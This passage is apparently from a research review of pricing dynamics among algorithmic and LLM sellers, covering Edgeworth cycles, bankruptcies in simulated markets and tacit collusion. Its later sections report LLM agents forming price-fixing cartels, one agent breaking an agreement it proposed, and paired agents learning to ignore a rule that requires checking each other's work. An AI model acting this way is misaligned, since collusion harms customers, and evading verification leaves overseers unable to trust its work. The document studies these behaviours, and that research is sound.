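But density also makes defection more attractive. If a cooperator and a defector are each linked to k cooperators, the cooperator earns 2k and the defector 3k. The defector is therefore 1.01^k times as likely to become a role model, which is about 10 per cent more likely with 10 neighbours and 64 per cent with 50. A defector also lowers the payoffs of the cooperators around it, so defection spreads fast once it starts.

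The network breaks up only after the defectors have taken over. When no cooperators are left, everyone's payoff is zero, and well-connected agents no longer attract more imitators. A newcomer that copies an agent with k links gains 0.6 + 0.85k links on average, while the agent that leaves takes about k links with it. By this rough calculation, the average falls to about four links per agent, and the network splits into pieces.

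Recovery begins when a newcomer happens to become a cooperator. It does badly at first, because it gives up some of its own payoff to help defectors and gets nothing back. But if another newcomer copies it and links to it, the two benefit each other. If the pair survives and attracts more cooperators, their payoffs soon exceed those of the remaining defectors. The network then becomes denser as cooperation spreads.

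This is a true recurring cycle, and it is endogenous by the earlier definition because the rare changes of strategy are part of the agents' behaviour. The cycle involves no prices or market power, and failure is not what makes agents leave. Imitation drives it, first building the network and then spreading the behaviour that destroys it. Recovery depends on the random changes of strategy, because without them a network of defectors could never produce another cooperator.

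The most important parameter is q, the probability of copying each of the role model's links. With the other parameters unchanged, the results were:

| q | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Agents have few links, whichever strategy they follow |
| 0.6 | Cooperators form small, separate groups, which are stable but not very prosperous |
| 0.75 to 0.9 | Cooperators build dense networks, which defectors can invade and break up |
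| Close to 1 | Defectors dominate a network that is well connected but poor |

Takeovers were about a hundred times rarer at 0.6 than at 0.75, and prosperity was highest near the value of q that produced the most takeovers. The value of p mattered little unless it was close to zero.

Cavaliere and colleagues also derived a condition for cooperators to outnumber defectors on average when payoffs have only a slight effect on who becomes a role model. In a large network where changes of strategy are rare, cooperators prevail if

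benefit/cost > (3 + 3ν + ν²) / (2ν + ν²), where ν = N(1 − q)

and N is the number of agents. With 100 agents, the benefit has to be about 1.07 times the cost when q is 0.85, and 2.33 times when q is 0.99. The formula explains why copying too many links favours defectors, but it doesn't predict how often the network collapses.

Denser links, rather than rigidity, explain these collapses, because they give defectors more cooperators to exploit. No agent changes its strategy after joining, whatever the value of q, and a network of cooperators is just as uniform when q is 0.6 as when it is 0.75.

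In later experiments with the same model, researchers looked for early signs of collapse. They removed the random changes of strategy, introduced a single defector into a network of cooperators, and repeated the test 20,000 times at each value of q. As collapse became more likely, the defectors took longer to disappear and reached higher numbers. Part of this trend comes from the measurement, because the researchers recorded each collapse as having a recovery rate of zero and the maximum number of defectors.

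The average number of links per agent also rose. This was the most consistent sign, but when payoffs had little effect on imitation, it was accurate only close to the collapse. It is probably the easiest to monitor in a real market, because nobody needs to know which agents are defectors.

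## Price wars, bankruptcies and the surviving seller

When two sellers keep undercutting each other, prices can fall and jump back up indefinitely, even if neither seller fails and nothing outside the market changes. This pattern is called an Edgeworth cycle, after the economist Francis Edgeworth, who described it in 1925. Automated sellers fall into it easily, and the consequences are more serious when the sellers can run out of money.

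### An Edgeworth cycle in numbers

*A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) gives an example that works well in whole numbers. Two sellers of identical goods, A and B, take turns choosing a price from 0 to 6. Production costs nothing, and customers buy 6 − p units at price p, all from the cheaper seller. The monopoly price is 3, which earns 9 per move.

| Move | A's price | B's price | Units sold | A earns | B earns |
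|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A raises its price | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B undercuts | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| A undercuts | 3 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| B undercuts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| A undercuts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B undercuts | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A earns 14 over these six moves and B earns 16. A earns less because it raised its price first, which let B undercut it at a high price. Each seller would so prefer the other to go first, and both may hesitate when the price reaches 0. If the sellers value future profit almost as much as present profit, Maskin and Tirole's formula gives a probability of about 70 per cent that a seller raises its price on its turn. With these delays, the two sellers together earn about 52 per cent of the monopoly profit.

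During the price war, neither seller gains by holding its price steady, because each expects the other to undercut it anyway. But the same market can also settle permanently at a price of 3 if each seller expects a price cut to start a war. The outcome depends on the sellers' expectations as well as on costs and demand.

A program that looks for booms and collapses in sales could wrongly flag an Edgeworth cycle. In the table, sales rise from 2 units to 6 in four moves, then fall back to 2 once A has raised its price and B has followed. Yet both sellers are still in business, no newcomer has arrived, and neither seller has gained a lasting lead. Prices can cycle like this for years without any change in who controls the market.

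### Price wars between pricebots

Researchers at IBM studied such price wars around 2000, when price-comparison sites were new. In *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart expected sellers to respond to these sites with "pricebots", programs that set prices automatically.

Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, simulated five pricebots selling the same product. Each pricebot set the price that would earn it the most until a rival changed its price. A quarter of the buyers looked at one seller, a quarter compared two, and half compared all five. The maximum prices buyers would pay were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and production cost nothing.

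The cheapest seller in this market gets 65 per cent of the buyers, and the most expensive gets 5 per cent, all of them people who looked at no other seller. The pricebots undercut each other until the price was about 0.02. At that point a seller can do equally well by giving up on careful shoppers and charging 0.5, which half of its remaining buyers will pay:

0.0196 × 0.98 × 65% ≈ 0.5 × 0.5 × 5% = 0.0125.

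So one pricebot raised its price to 0.5, the others undercut it, and the price war began again. The sellers still earned 0.0337 each on average, about two thirds of the 0.05 they would have earned as a cartel.

A cruder pricebot did better. It kept moving its price in the same direction until its profit fell, then reversed. Five of these earned 0.0387 each. But when Kephart and colleagues put one short-sighted optimiser among four of them, the optimiser earned 0.0690 and the others only 0.0225. If sellers could choose their own software, they would probably all switch to the optimiser and end up with lower profits.

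Making the pricebots look further ahead shortened the price wars. In a market with two sellers, short-sighted pricebots earned 0.0892 each. Two sellers that used Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run profit from each price, earned 0.1254 and 0.1171. Their prices still cycled but never fell below 0.44.

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, put two Q-learning sellers in Maskin and Tirole's market. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended at a fixed price above the competitive level, including 241 at the monopoly price. With 25 prices, the sellers usually ended up in Edgeworth cycles. Because Q-learning cannot learn to choose at random as Maskin and Tirole's sellers do, the same seller always raised its price first, and the other took advantage every time. An average price can hide the difference between fixed prices and cycles. When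 Siegieda (2026) sorted runs of the same market by their price patterns, some had settled at the monopoly price, while others had volatile cycles with a similar average.

Prices can also cycle when the sellers are LLMs. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash sell identical goods for 300 rounds, with full access to each other's past prices. With three copies, the price repeatedly fell towards the competitive level and then jumped back up. It stayed mostly between 0.11 and 0.35, with a maximum allowed price of 0.36. All three sellers were still making money in the last 100 rounds, with 42, 34 and 23 per cent of the profit. With four copies, the price reached the maximum in round 74 and stayed there. These were single runs, so the difference may not be due to the number of sellers.

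### The Crash

The pricebots could not go bankrupt, no matter how long a price war lasted. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) gave LLM sellers limited cash and daily bills in an experiment called "The Crash".

Five firms, all running on the same model, sell one product for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with 500 in cash. Every morning it sees its cash and stock, its results from the last three days, and a sample of its rivals' prices from the day before. It then sets a price and decides how much stock to buy. About 30 of the 50 consumers shop on a typical day. In the basic version, each shopper compares three random firms and buys from the cheapest.

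A firm's profit for the day is

profit = P × S − c × B − f − τ × C,

where P is its price, S the units it sells, B the units it buys and C its cash. The unit cost c is 1, the overhead f is 2 a day, and τ is a 5 per cent tax on cash. If a firm's cash falls below zero, it is bankrupt and leaves the market permanently.

The tax makes it hard to survive a price war. Suppose a firm with 500 in cash buys six units and sells them for 2 each in one day. It takes in 12 and pays 6 for stock, 2 in overhead and 25 in tax, so it loses 21. By this formula, if the firm neither bought nor sold anything, it would go bankrupt after 51 days. Without the tax, it would last about 250 days.

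A firm can also fail while charging more than unit cost. If the 30 shoppers divided equally among the firms, each firm would have to charge 1.33 to cover its overhead.

Karten and colleagues ran the basic version three times with each of three models:

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% (13 of 15) | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% (10 of 15) | 3.69 |
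| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling below unit cost. Most failed, and in most runs a single survivor then raised its price. Only two firms survived across the three Gemini runs, so at least one market lost all its sellers. Five GPT firms survived, so at least one of those markets ended with two or more sellers, and monopolists did not set all of its high prices.

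The Sonnet firms settled on a price that kept all of them in business, with thin margins and almost no volatility. Since the rules were the same for every model, this suggests that the models' pricing habits helped cause the crashes.

### Why comparing more sellers led to more failures

Karten and colleagues also changed the number of firms that each shopper compared. If all five prices differ and no firm runs out of stock, the 30 daily shoppers divide as follows:

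| Firm | Shoppers compare 1 firm | Shoppers compare 3 firms | Shoppers compare 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Second cheapest | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Third cheapest | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth cheapest | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Most expensive | 6 | 0 | 0 |

When shoppers look at only one firm, a price cut brings no extra customers. When they compare three of the five firms, the two most expensive sell nothing. The cheapest can then cover its overhead by charging 1.11, but the third cheapest needs to charge 1.67. When shoppers compare all five, a firm priced a penny above the cheapest loses every sale, so it has to undercut its rivals or spend its cash reserves.

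When shoppers could see all five firms' prices, more than 65 per cent of firms failed whichever model they used, even when Karten and colleagues instructed all of them not to sell below cost. The Sonnet firms' stability therefore also depended on shoppers seeing only some of the prices. Shopping agents that check every seller could put real shops under similar pressure, though real shops, unlike the firms in the Crash, can also compete on quality or delivery.

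The introduction to *Agent Bazaar* offers a different explanation, that firms undercut more aggressively when they see more of their rivals' prices. But the experiment varied how many firms shoppers compared, and the table shows that this alone gives firms a strong reason to undercut.

### Price floors and a trained model

Karten and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a "stabilizing firm", an ordinary LLM seller with extra instructions to charge enough to cover its costs and overhead, buy stock cautiously, and ignore rivals' price cuts. It also reviewed its most successful past days before each decision.

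When shoppers looked at only one firm and three of the five firms were stabilizing, between 13 and 20 per cent of firms failed, depending on the model. When shoppers compared three firms, more than 80 per cent of Gemini and GPT firms went bankrupt with the same number of stabilizing firms. When all five firms were stabilizing, the Gemini failure rate fell to 7 per cent.

A few stabilizing firms may not help. If three firms hold their prices and two undercut them, the two cheaper firms get 27 of the 30 shoppers. The other three get about one each and would have to charge 3 to cover their overhead. Karten and colleagues say that stabilizing firms reduced bankruptcies for every model, but their figures include an exception. When shoppers compared three firms, GPT's failure rate rose from 67 per cent with no stabilizing firms to more than 80 per cent with three. With so few runs, the increase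 could be due to chance.

In the stable markets, prices were between 1.45 and 2.69 times unit cost. Shoppers paid less than they did after a crash, but more than they would have during a price war. When all five sellers refuse to follow a price cut, the market is also close to collusion, the opposite problem.

As a second remedy, Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for keeping the market healthy. Its stability score, which combines the survival rate with how steady prices are, rose from 0.39 to 0.64, and prices settled near 2. The survival rate of ordinary firms in the same markets rose from zero to 68 per cent, probably because the trained firms no longer dragged prices down.

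However, the training markets lasted only 32 days. With the usual starting cash and costs, a firm that did nothing for 32 days would still have about 65 left. The ordinary firms that failed before training must therefore have lost money by selling below cost or buying stock they couldn't sell. Training the other sellers reduced those losses, but the 68 per cent survival rate doesn't show that the firms would last a year. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the trained model against rivals that keep adapting.

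### Why the Crash is not a cycle

The Crash goes from price war to bankruptcies to high prices, rather than from boom to concentration, rigidity and collapse. The market doesn't begin with a boom, because all five firms are there from the first day and the expected number of shoppers never changes. Collapse also comes before concentration and causes it by reducing the number of sellers.

The survivors kept changing their prices, which in the Gemini runs stayed high but varied a great deal. The market's structure was fixed, however: the rules allow no new firms and bankrupt firms never return, so the sequence cannot repeat.

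Three runs per setting are also too few to tell how often these crashes happen. Counting 15 firms instead of three runs doesn't solve this problem, because firms in the same market tend to fail together. The difference between 13 Gemini failures and 10 GPT failures is therefore weak evidence that one model is safer than the other.

The contrast between Gemini and Sonnet is more convincing. At least three firms failed in every Gemini run, and none failed in any Sonnet run. If the models were equally prone to crashes, three crashes in six runs would all be in Gemini runs only one time in twenty. The effect of comparing more sellers has better support, because it appeared with all three models in 108 runs. But every run had the same costs, tax and number of firms, so the results could be quite different in a market where sellers can build up reserves.

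### What entry would probably change

If new firms could enter, they would have good reason to after a crash. A lone survivor that charged 3.42 and served all 30 shoppers would make about 70 a day before tax. A newcomer with 500 in cash could charge 3 and take most of the survivor's customers.

The survivor could respond with another price war. At that level of profit, its cash would eventually reach about 1,400. But because the tax takes 5 per cent a day, it could last only 70 days without sales, compared with 51 for the newcomer. Without the tax, the survivor's larger reserves would be a much greater advantage.

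The possibility of entry might also make the first price war milder. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to study pricing in a market where failing firms leave for good. Permanent exit made early price competition fiercer, because a seller that outlasted its rivals gained their customers and could charge more later. When firms had different costs, driving out a rival could be part of an equilibrium. The firms in the Crash all had the same costs, and they may have failed to see where their price cuts would lead. But if any of them were trying to outlast their rivals, the prospect of new competitors would give them less reason to do so.

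Some direct evidence shows how an extra seller affects prices, though not after a crash. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) added a third seller to a market with two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1. The third seller set its prices at random around the competitive price for two sellers. Garra ran the market seven times with each of two prompts, and in all 14 runs the LLM sellers charged less than the new competitive price of about 1.38. Their averages were 1.33 and 1.29.

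Those sellers had no overhead and could not go bankrupt. In the Crash, prices that low might cause another round of failures. If newcomers arrived only when profits were high, the market could cycle repeatedly through price war, bankruptcies, high prices and entry. Unlike an Edgeworth cycle, this would change which sellers controlled the market as well as the prices they charged.

Other entry rules could produce different results. If a newcomer immediately replaced every bankrupt firm, no survivor would have time to raise its price, and the price war might continue as firms kept failing. If newcomers priced like the Sonnet firms and shoppers compared no more than three sellers, the cycle might stop after one round.

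## Collusion among LLM sellers

Sellers can charge the monopoly price without any of them becoming a monopolist. If five water sellers all charge it and each keeps a fifth of the customers, the HHI is 2,000, the same as if they competed hard and split the market equally. In the Crash, sellers charged high prices after most of their rivals had gone bankrupt. Colluding sellers can charge them while every rival is still in business, so a program that measures only concentration will miss the collusion.

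Newcomers are a threat to both a lone surviving seller and a group of colluding sellers. Colluding sellers are also a threat to each other, because each could earn more, at least for a while, by undercutting the rest.

### How patient sellers have to be

Suppose n sellers offer identical goods at the same cost and together earn a profit of 60 per round when they all charge the monopoly price. If they share it equally, each earns 60/n. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny takes almost the entire 60 for one round. Its rivals then cut their prices to cost and keep them there, so no seller makes a profit again.

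Whether cheating pays depends on the seller's patience, δ, which is the value it puts today on a profit of 1 in the next round. Charging the high price for ever is worth

60/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 60 / [n(1 − δ)],

and cheating is worth 60. The sellers can therefore hold the price if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers earn 30 each and need a δ of at least 0.5. Three earn 20 each and need 0.67, and five earn 12 each and need 0.8. With more sellers, each earns less from cooperating, but the payoff from cheating stays the same.

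Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive a more general condition for two sellers whose products need not be identical:

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N),

where D is what a seller earns in the round when it cheats, C what it earns by colluding, and N what it earns under competition. For the two water brands in the first example, these were 40.50, 36 and 32, so each seller needs a δ of at least 0.53.

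Sellers that change their prices daily pass this test easily. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, δ from one day to the next is about 0.9997, so by the formula for identical goods more than 3,000 sellers could collude, though nobody expects that to happen. The formula gives only the condition under which a high price can last once every seller expects the others to hold it. Equally patient sellers can also settle at the competitive price, and the theory doesn't determine which of the two a group of LLMs will reach.

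### Price wars as part of collusion

The calculation above assumes that sellers notice every price cut. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled sellers that can't. A seller that has a bad round doesn't know whether demand was weak or a rival secretly cut its price. If sellers ignored bad rounds, secret price cuts would go unpunished, so they respond to every sufficiently bad round with a price war of limited length and then return to the high price.

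In a simplified version, two sellers split a profit of 60 each round, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and one round in ten has no customers. A seller that cheats in a normal round gains an extra 30. A one-round price war would then cost it only about 22 in future profit, so cheating pays. A two-round war would cost it about 39, so it deters cheating. Even though neither seller cheats, the rounds without customers set off a two-round price war about once every twelve rounds.

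So collusion can repeatedly break down and return as part of its normal operation. These price wars don't amount to the four-phase cycle, because no seller leaves the market and each war starts with a fall in demand that no agent caused. Most experiments with LLM sellers also rule out such wars by design, since each seller sees exactly what its rivals charged.

### From Q-learning to language models

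Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning sellers set prices repeatedly in a simulated market with slightly different products. The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both then returned to the high price.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in the same market for 300 rounds. They told each seller to maximise long-run profit and gave it a record of recent rounds and its own notes. An incompetent seller might overcharge by accident, so they first tested GPT-4 as a monopolist. In all three runs it came close to the most profitable price within 100 rounds, and it then earned 99 per cent of the possible profit in 96 per cent of the remaining rounds.

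Pairs of GPT-4 sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected the size of the gap. The sellers' written plans often included concerns about price wars. Fish and colleagues tested whether these concerns affected prices by restarting sellers with altered plans and comparing what they charged. According to Garra's summary of the results, the sellers avoided price cuts partly because they anticipated retaliation.

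Sellers can also collude by dividing up products. Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents run two firms in Cournot competition, choosing how much of two goods to sell. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. The agents exchanged no messages, but each firm withdrew from the good that its rival made more cheaply. This kind of collusion does raise the HHI, which approaches 10,000 for each good even though both firms survive. The cheaper producer would sell more under competition too, but complete withdrawal by its rival leaves customers facing a monopoly.

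### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues used a small open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for the sellers in a market like Calvano's. The prompt gave each seller a value of δ to use. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or at round 1,000 if that didn't happen. They ran each version of the experiment ten times.

With δ at zero, two sellers charged the competitive price, $1.47. With δ at 0.95, they charged $1.80. Keppo and colleagues then added more patient sellers and reported price rises of 36, 11 and 3 per cent with three, four and five. But they measured every rise against $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. Additional sellers lower the competitive price, and the market's demand formula gives the right benchmark for each case:

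| Sellers | Price | Rise above $1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Rise above that price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% | Never |

Three sellers charged $2.00, the monopoly price for a market of that size. Five sellers charged less, but still well above the competitive price for their market. Their true average price was higher than the recorded one, because Keppo and colleagues used the lowest final-round price for runs that never settled. The five sellers may have been colluding loosely or still searching for a good price.

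The drop seems to occur because larger groups have trouble finding a common price in the first place. The sellers' reasoning supports this, since groups of three wrote confidently about matching each other, while groups of five wrote about being undercut. Lack of patience doesn't explain the drop, because in this market four sellers need a δ of a little over 0.5 to hold the monopoly price and five need about 0.6, both far below the 0.95 in their prompts.

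### Unlike sellers

Keppo and colleagues also tested pairs of sellers that differed in some way:

| Pair | Rise above the competitive price |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one that values only the current round | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other doesn't | 7% |
| One large model, one small | 21% |
| An LLM and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
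| An LLM and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |

Theory predicts that poor information weakens collusion. If a rival notices a price cut only half the time, the water sellers need a δ of 0.69 instead of 0.53 to keep colluding. In the experiment, prices fell for a simpler reason. In a typical run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60, and the rival noticed that this price never changed and charged $1.55.

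The pairs with a Q-learner never settled, because the Q-learner kept jumping between prices and didn't respond to the LLM's attempts to hold a steady one. Consistent with this, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, differences between sellers lowered prices, but not below the monopoly price of $1.92. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, while pairs with unequal patience charged $2.00 and pairs with unequal information charged $2.09. By the market's demand formula, two sellers charging $2.31 earn 29 per cent less than a cartel could, and two charging $2.00 earn only about 1 per cent less.

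An instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers overreacted to it, lowering their price to $1.04, below the competitive price of $1.47 and just above their unit cost of $1. Sellers with overheads could go bankrupt at prices that low.

### Four models in one market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran the largest test of mixed markets. Four sellers, run by the cheapest models from four companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), set prices for 200 rounds. Each seller saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own short notes. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times and measured profits over the last 50 rounds on a scale from 0 per cent (competitive profit) to 100 per cent (monopoly profit). The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

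| Sellers | Position on the profit scale | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

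The GPT sellers earned less than competitive profit because most of their prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Profits alone would have made these markets look competitive, even though customers were worse off than under a cartel.

Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models almost stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini therefore started higher, and they usually settled at a higher price. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the price settled at its opening level of 3.00. The sellers described this in their notes as stable cooperation, although each earned less than half the competitive profit.

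On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with one model. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive. The effects of particular pairs are less certain, because none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons Lee made.

When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini sellers held prices up, but the DeepSeek sellers profited more. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller extra profit equal to 28 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. It hardly affects concentration. The demand formula implies that each DeepSeek seller sold about 27 per cent more than each Gemini seller, which raises the HHI from 2,500 to only about 2,535.

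When a rival undercut a Gemini seller after round 30, the seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time. Claude sellers did so 18 per cent of the time. In the theory of repeated games, the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, but these sellers kept prices high while rarely retaliating.

### Do LLM sellers punish price cuts?

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested directly whether sellers punish a rival's price cut. They copied a running market with two sellers, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the other seller's next price with its price in the original market. If both were charging 1.81 and one dropped to 1.63, a rival that fully matched the cut would also charge 1.63. Even a seller maximising only its current profit would match 29 to 44 per cent of the cut, so Tran and Yu looked for a stronger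 response that also made the cut unprofitable.

When a seller cheated by cutting its price, Q-learners clearly punished it, cutting their own prices by 1.3 times as much. Of nine pricing agents run on prompted LLMs, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating. It matched price cuts almost exactly, but its prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of eight sessions.

The models' written plans were a poor guide to their behaviour. Price wars or retaliation came up in up to 16 per cent of the open models' responses, but these models never retaliated. This casts doubt on similar evidence, such as the 97 statements by the larger model about avoiding price wars that Keppo and colleagues counted in one run.

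Tran and Yu also challenge a statistical test that Fish and colleagues used, which checks whether a seller's price follows its rival's previous price. An LLM instructed to maximise only its current profit also passed, although it had no reason to threaten its rival. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so the original interpretation could still be right for it.

They then trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning. Its behaviour depended on the rival it trained against:

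- Copies of itself taught it a fixed mark-up, close to the competitive price, that ignored what the other seller did.
- A rival that always copied its last price taught it to charge high prices and never undercut.
- A rival that often undercut it taught it to match price cuts.

When Tran and Yu paired the second version with a copy of itself, both sellers charged about twice their cost, and neither reacted to a 10 per cent price cut by the other. Undercutting would have been profitable, but both had learned not to do it. Pairs of the third version usually charged the same high price, and in four of nine training runs they punished a 10 per cent cut enough to make it unprofitable. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even in those runs.

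If sellers don't punish price cuts, a seller that cuts its price takes customers from the others without starting a price war, so a sudden collapse in prices is less likely. The high price is also harder to sustain, because any seller that tries a lower one will find it more profitable.

### When sellers can talk

Sellers that exchange messages can agree on a price instead of searching for one. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by round 3, while those without one matched each other's prices to the penny on a public list. Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion but publishes no prices or profits. The agreement is clear evidence of collusion, but the matching is weaker evidence because competing sellers of identical goods would also charge identical prices.

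Agents have also formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and can email the other agents. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

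Later models varied in how much they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a match in which Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

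A match in July 2026 shows how quickly such an agreement can fail. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others accepted, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

The one-cent cut is an example of the temptation in the patience formula. If every customer bought from the cheapest machine, the cut would have tripled Sol's sales and reduced its margin only from 65 to 64 cents. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. It is unclear from one match how much the broken promise contributed to this result, because the agents also differed in how well they handled suppliers and stock.

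### Does collusion break down and return?

Many of these experiments could not have detected a breakdown. Keppo and colleagues stopped each run as soon as prices had stayed close together for 100 rounds, so they never saw what happened afterwards. Lee let every run continue, and prices mostly stayed the same. After round 30, Claude sellers changed their prices in 3 per cent of rounds and Gemini sellers in 8 per cent. Trial runs of 300 rounds ended with almost the same prices as runs of 200.

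Bichler and colleagues found a recurring pattern, which they call "anchor-and-harvest", when two LLM sellers received information in different forms. One saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price each round. The other saw only a summary of its own results and chose probabilities over a list of prices. The first seller set a very high price, and the second learned to sell just below it. Occasionally, the first seller briefly cut its price to win customers, then returned to the very high price. Prices fell and recovered repeatedly, but both sellers kept their prices above cost and neither went out of business.

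In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) asked what happens to established collusion when someone intervenes. In the main experiment, which involves no prices, two agents check each other's programming work. A rule lets them accept work only after reading the complete record of the partner's tests. The record never fits into their 200-character messages, so following the rule means rejecting everything. Because the reward usually favours acceptance, pairs learn to ignore the rule.

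Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models and restarted them under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents broke the rule:

| What changed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stopped, and a new agent replaced one partner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
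| Rewards continued, and a new agent replaced one partner | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Rewards stopped, and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion often continued after the incentive was removed. Replacing a partner ended it only when there was no reward, and even then the remaining agent usually kept accepting unverified work. While rewards continued, the newcomer also learned to break the rule. With GPT-6 Luna, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

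Collusion appears to depend on how much the agents remember. In a small test with five GPT-6 Luna pairs, Cahyono stopped the rewards and let each agent remember only its last five episodes. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and it ended at once when the agents remembered only two episodes. A pricing agent with a short memory might likewise forget why it was holding its price, but nobody has tested this.

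These results may not carry over to prices. An agent loses nothing if it keeps accepting its partner's work after the rewards stop, but a seller that is alone in keeping its price high loses customers every round.

Cahyono also ran two small pilots with prices. In one, buyers and sellers both named prices, and the price never moved whatever Cahyono changed. Even sellers without memory copied it from the public record of trades. In the other, five pairs of GPT-6 Luna sellers played 30 rounds, and three of the pairs settled into a band around the monopoly price. Cahyono then continued each of those three markets for 10 more rounds under three conditions: with both original sellers, with one replaced, and with both replaced. Prices stayed in the band for all 30 rounds across the three markets when both sellers remained, for 9 of 30 when one was replaced, and for 1 of 30 when both were.

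Replacing a seller ended the collusion, but customers did not benefit because new sellers set their first prices near the maximum allowed, above even the monopoly price. This pilot ended too soon to show whether collusion would return. It had originally taken 13 to 23 rounds to form, and Cahyono observed only 10 rounds after the replacement.

If new sellers in real markets behaved like this, entry could interrupt collusion without starting a price war. Collusion might then resume once the newcomer learned what the others charge. Over a long period, sellers would move in and out of collusion, but each interruption would require a new seller to enter.

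### Why the experiments disagree

Prompts are one reason. In Vending-Bench Arena, the prompt threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's account of the tests. That gives an agent a strong motive both to fix prices and to cheat on the deal. Agents can also respond to changes that should make no difference. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, six of seven open-model agents moved to a different point between the competitive and monopoly prices.

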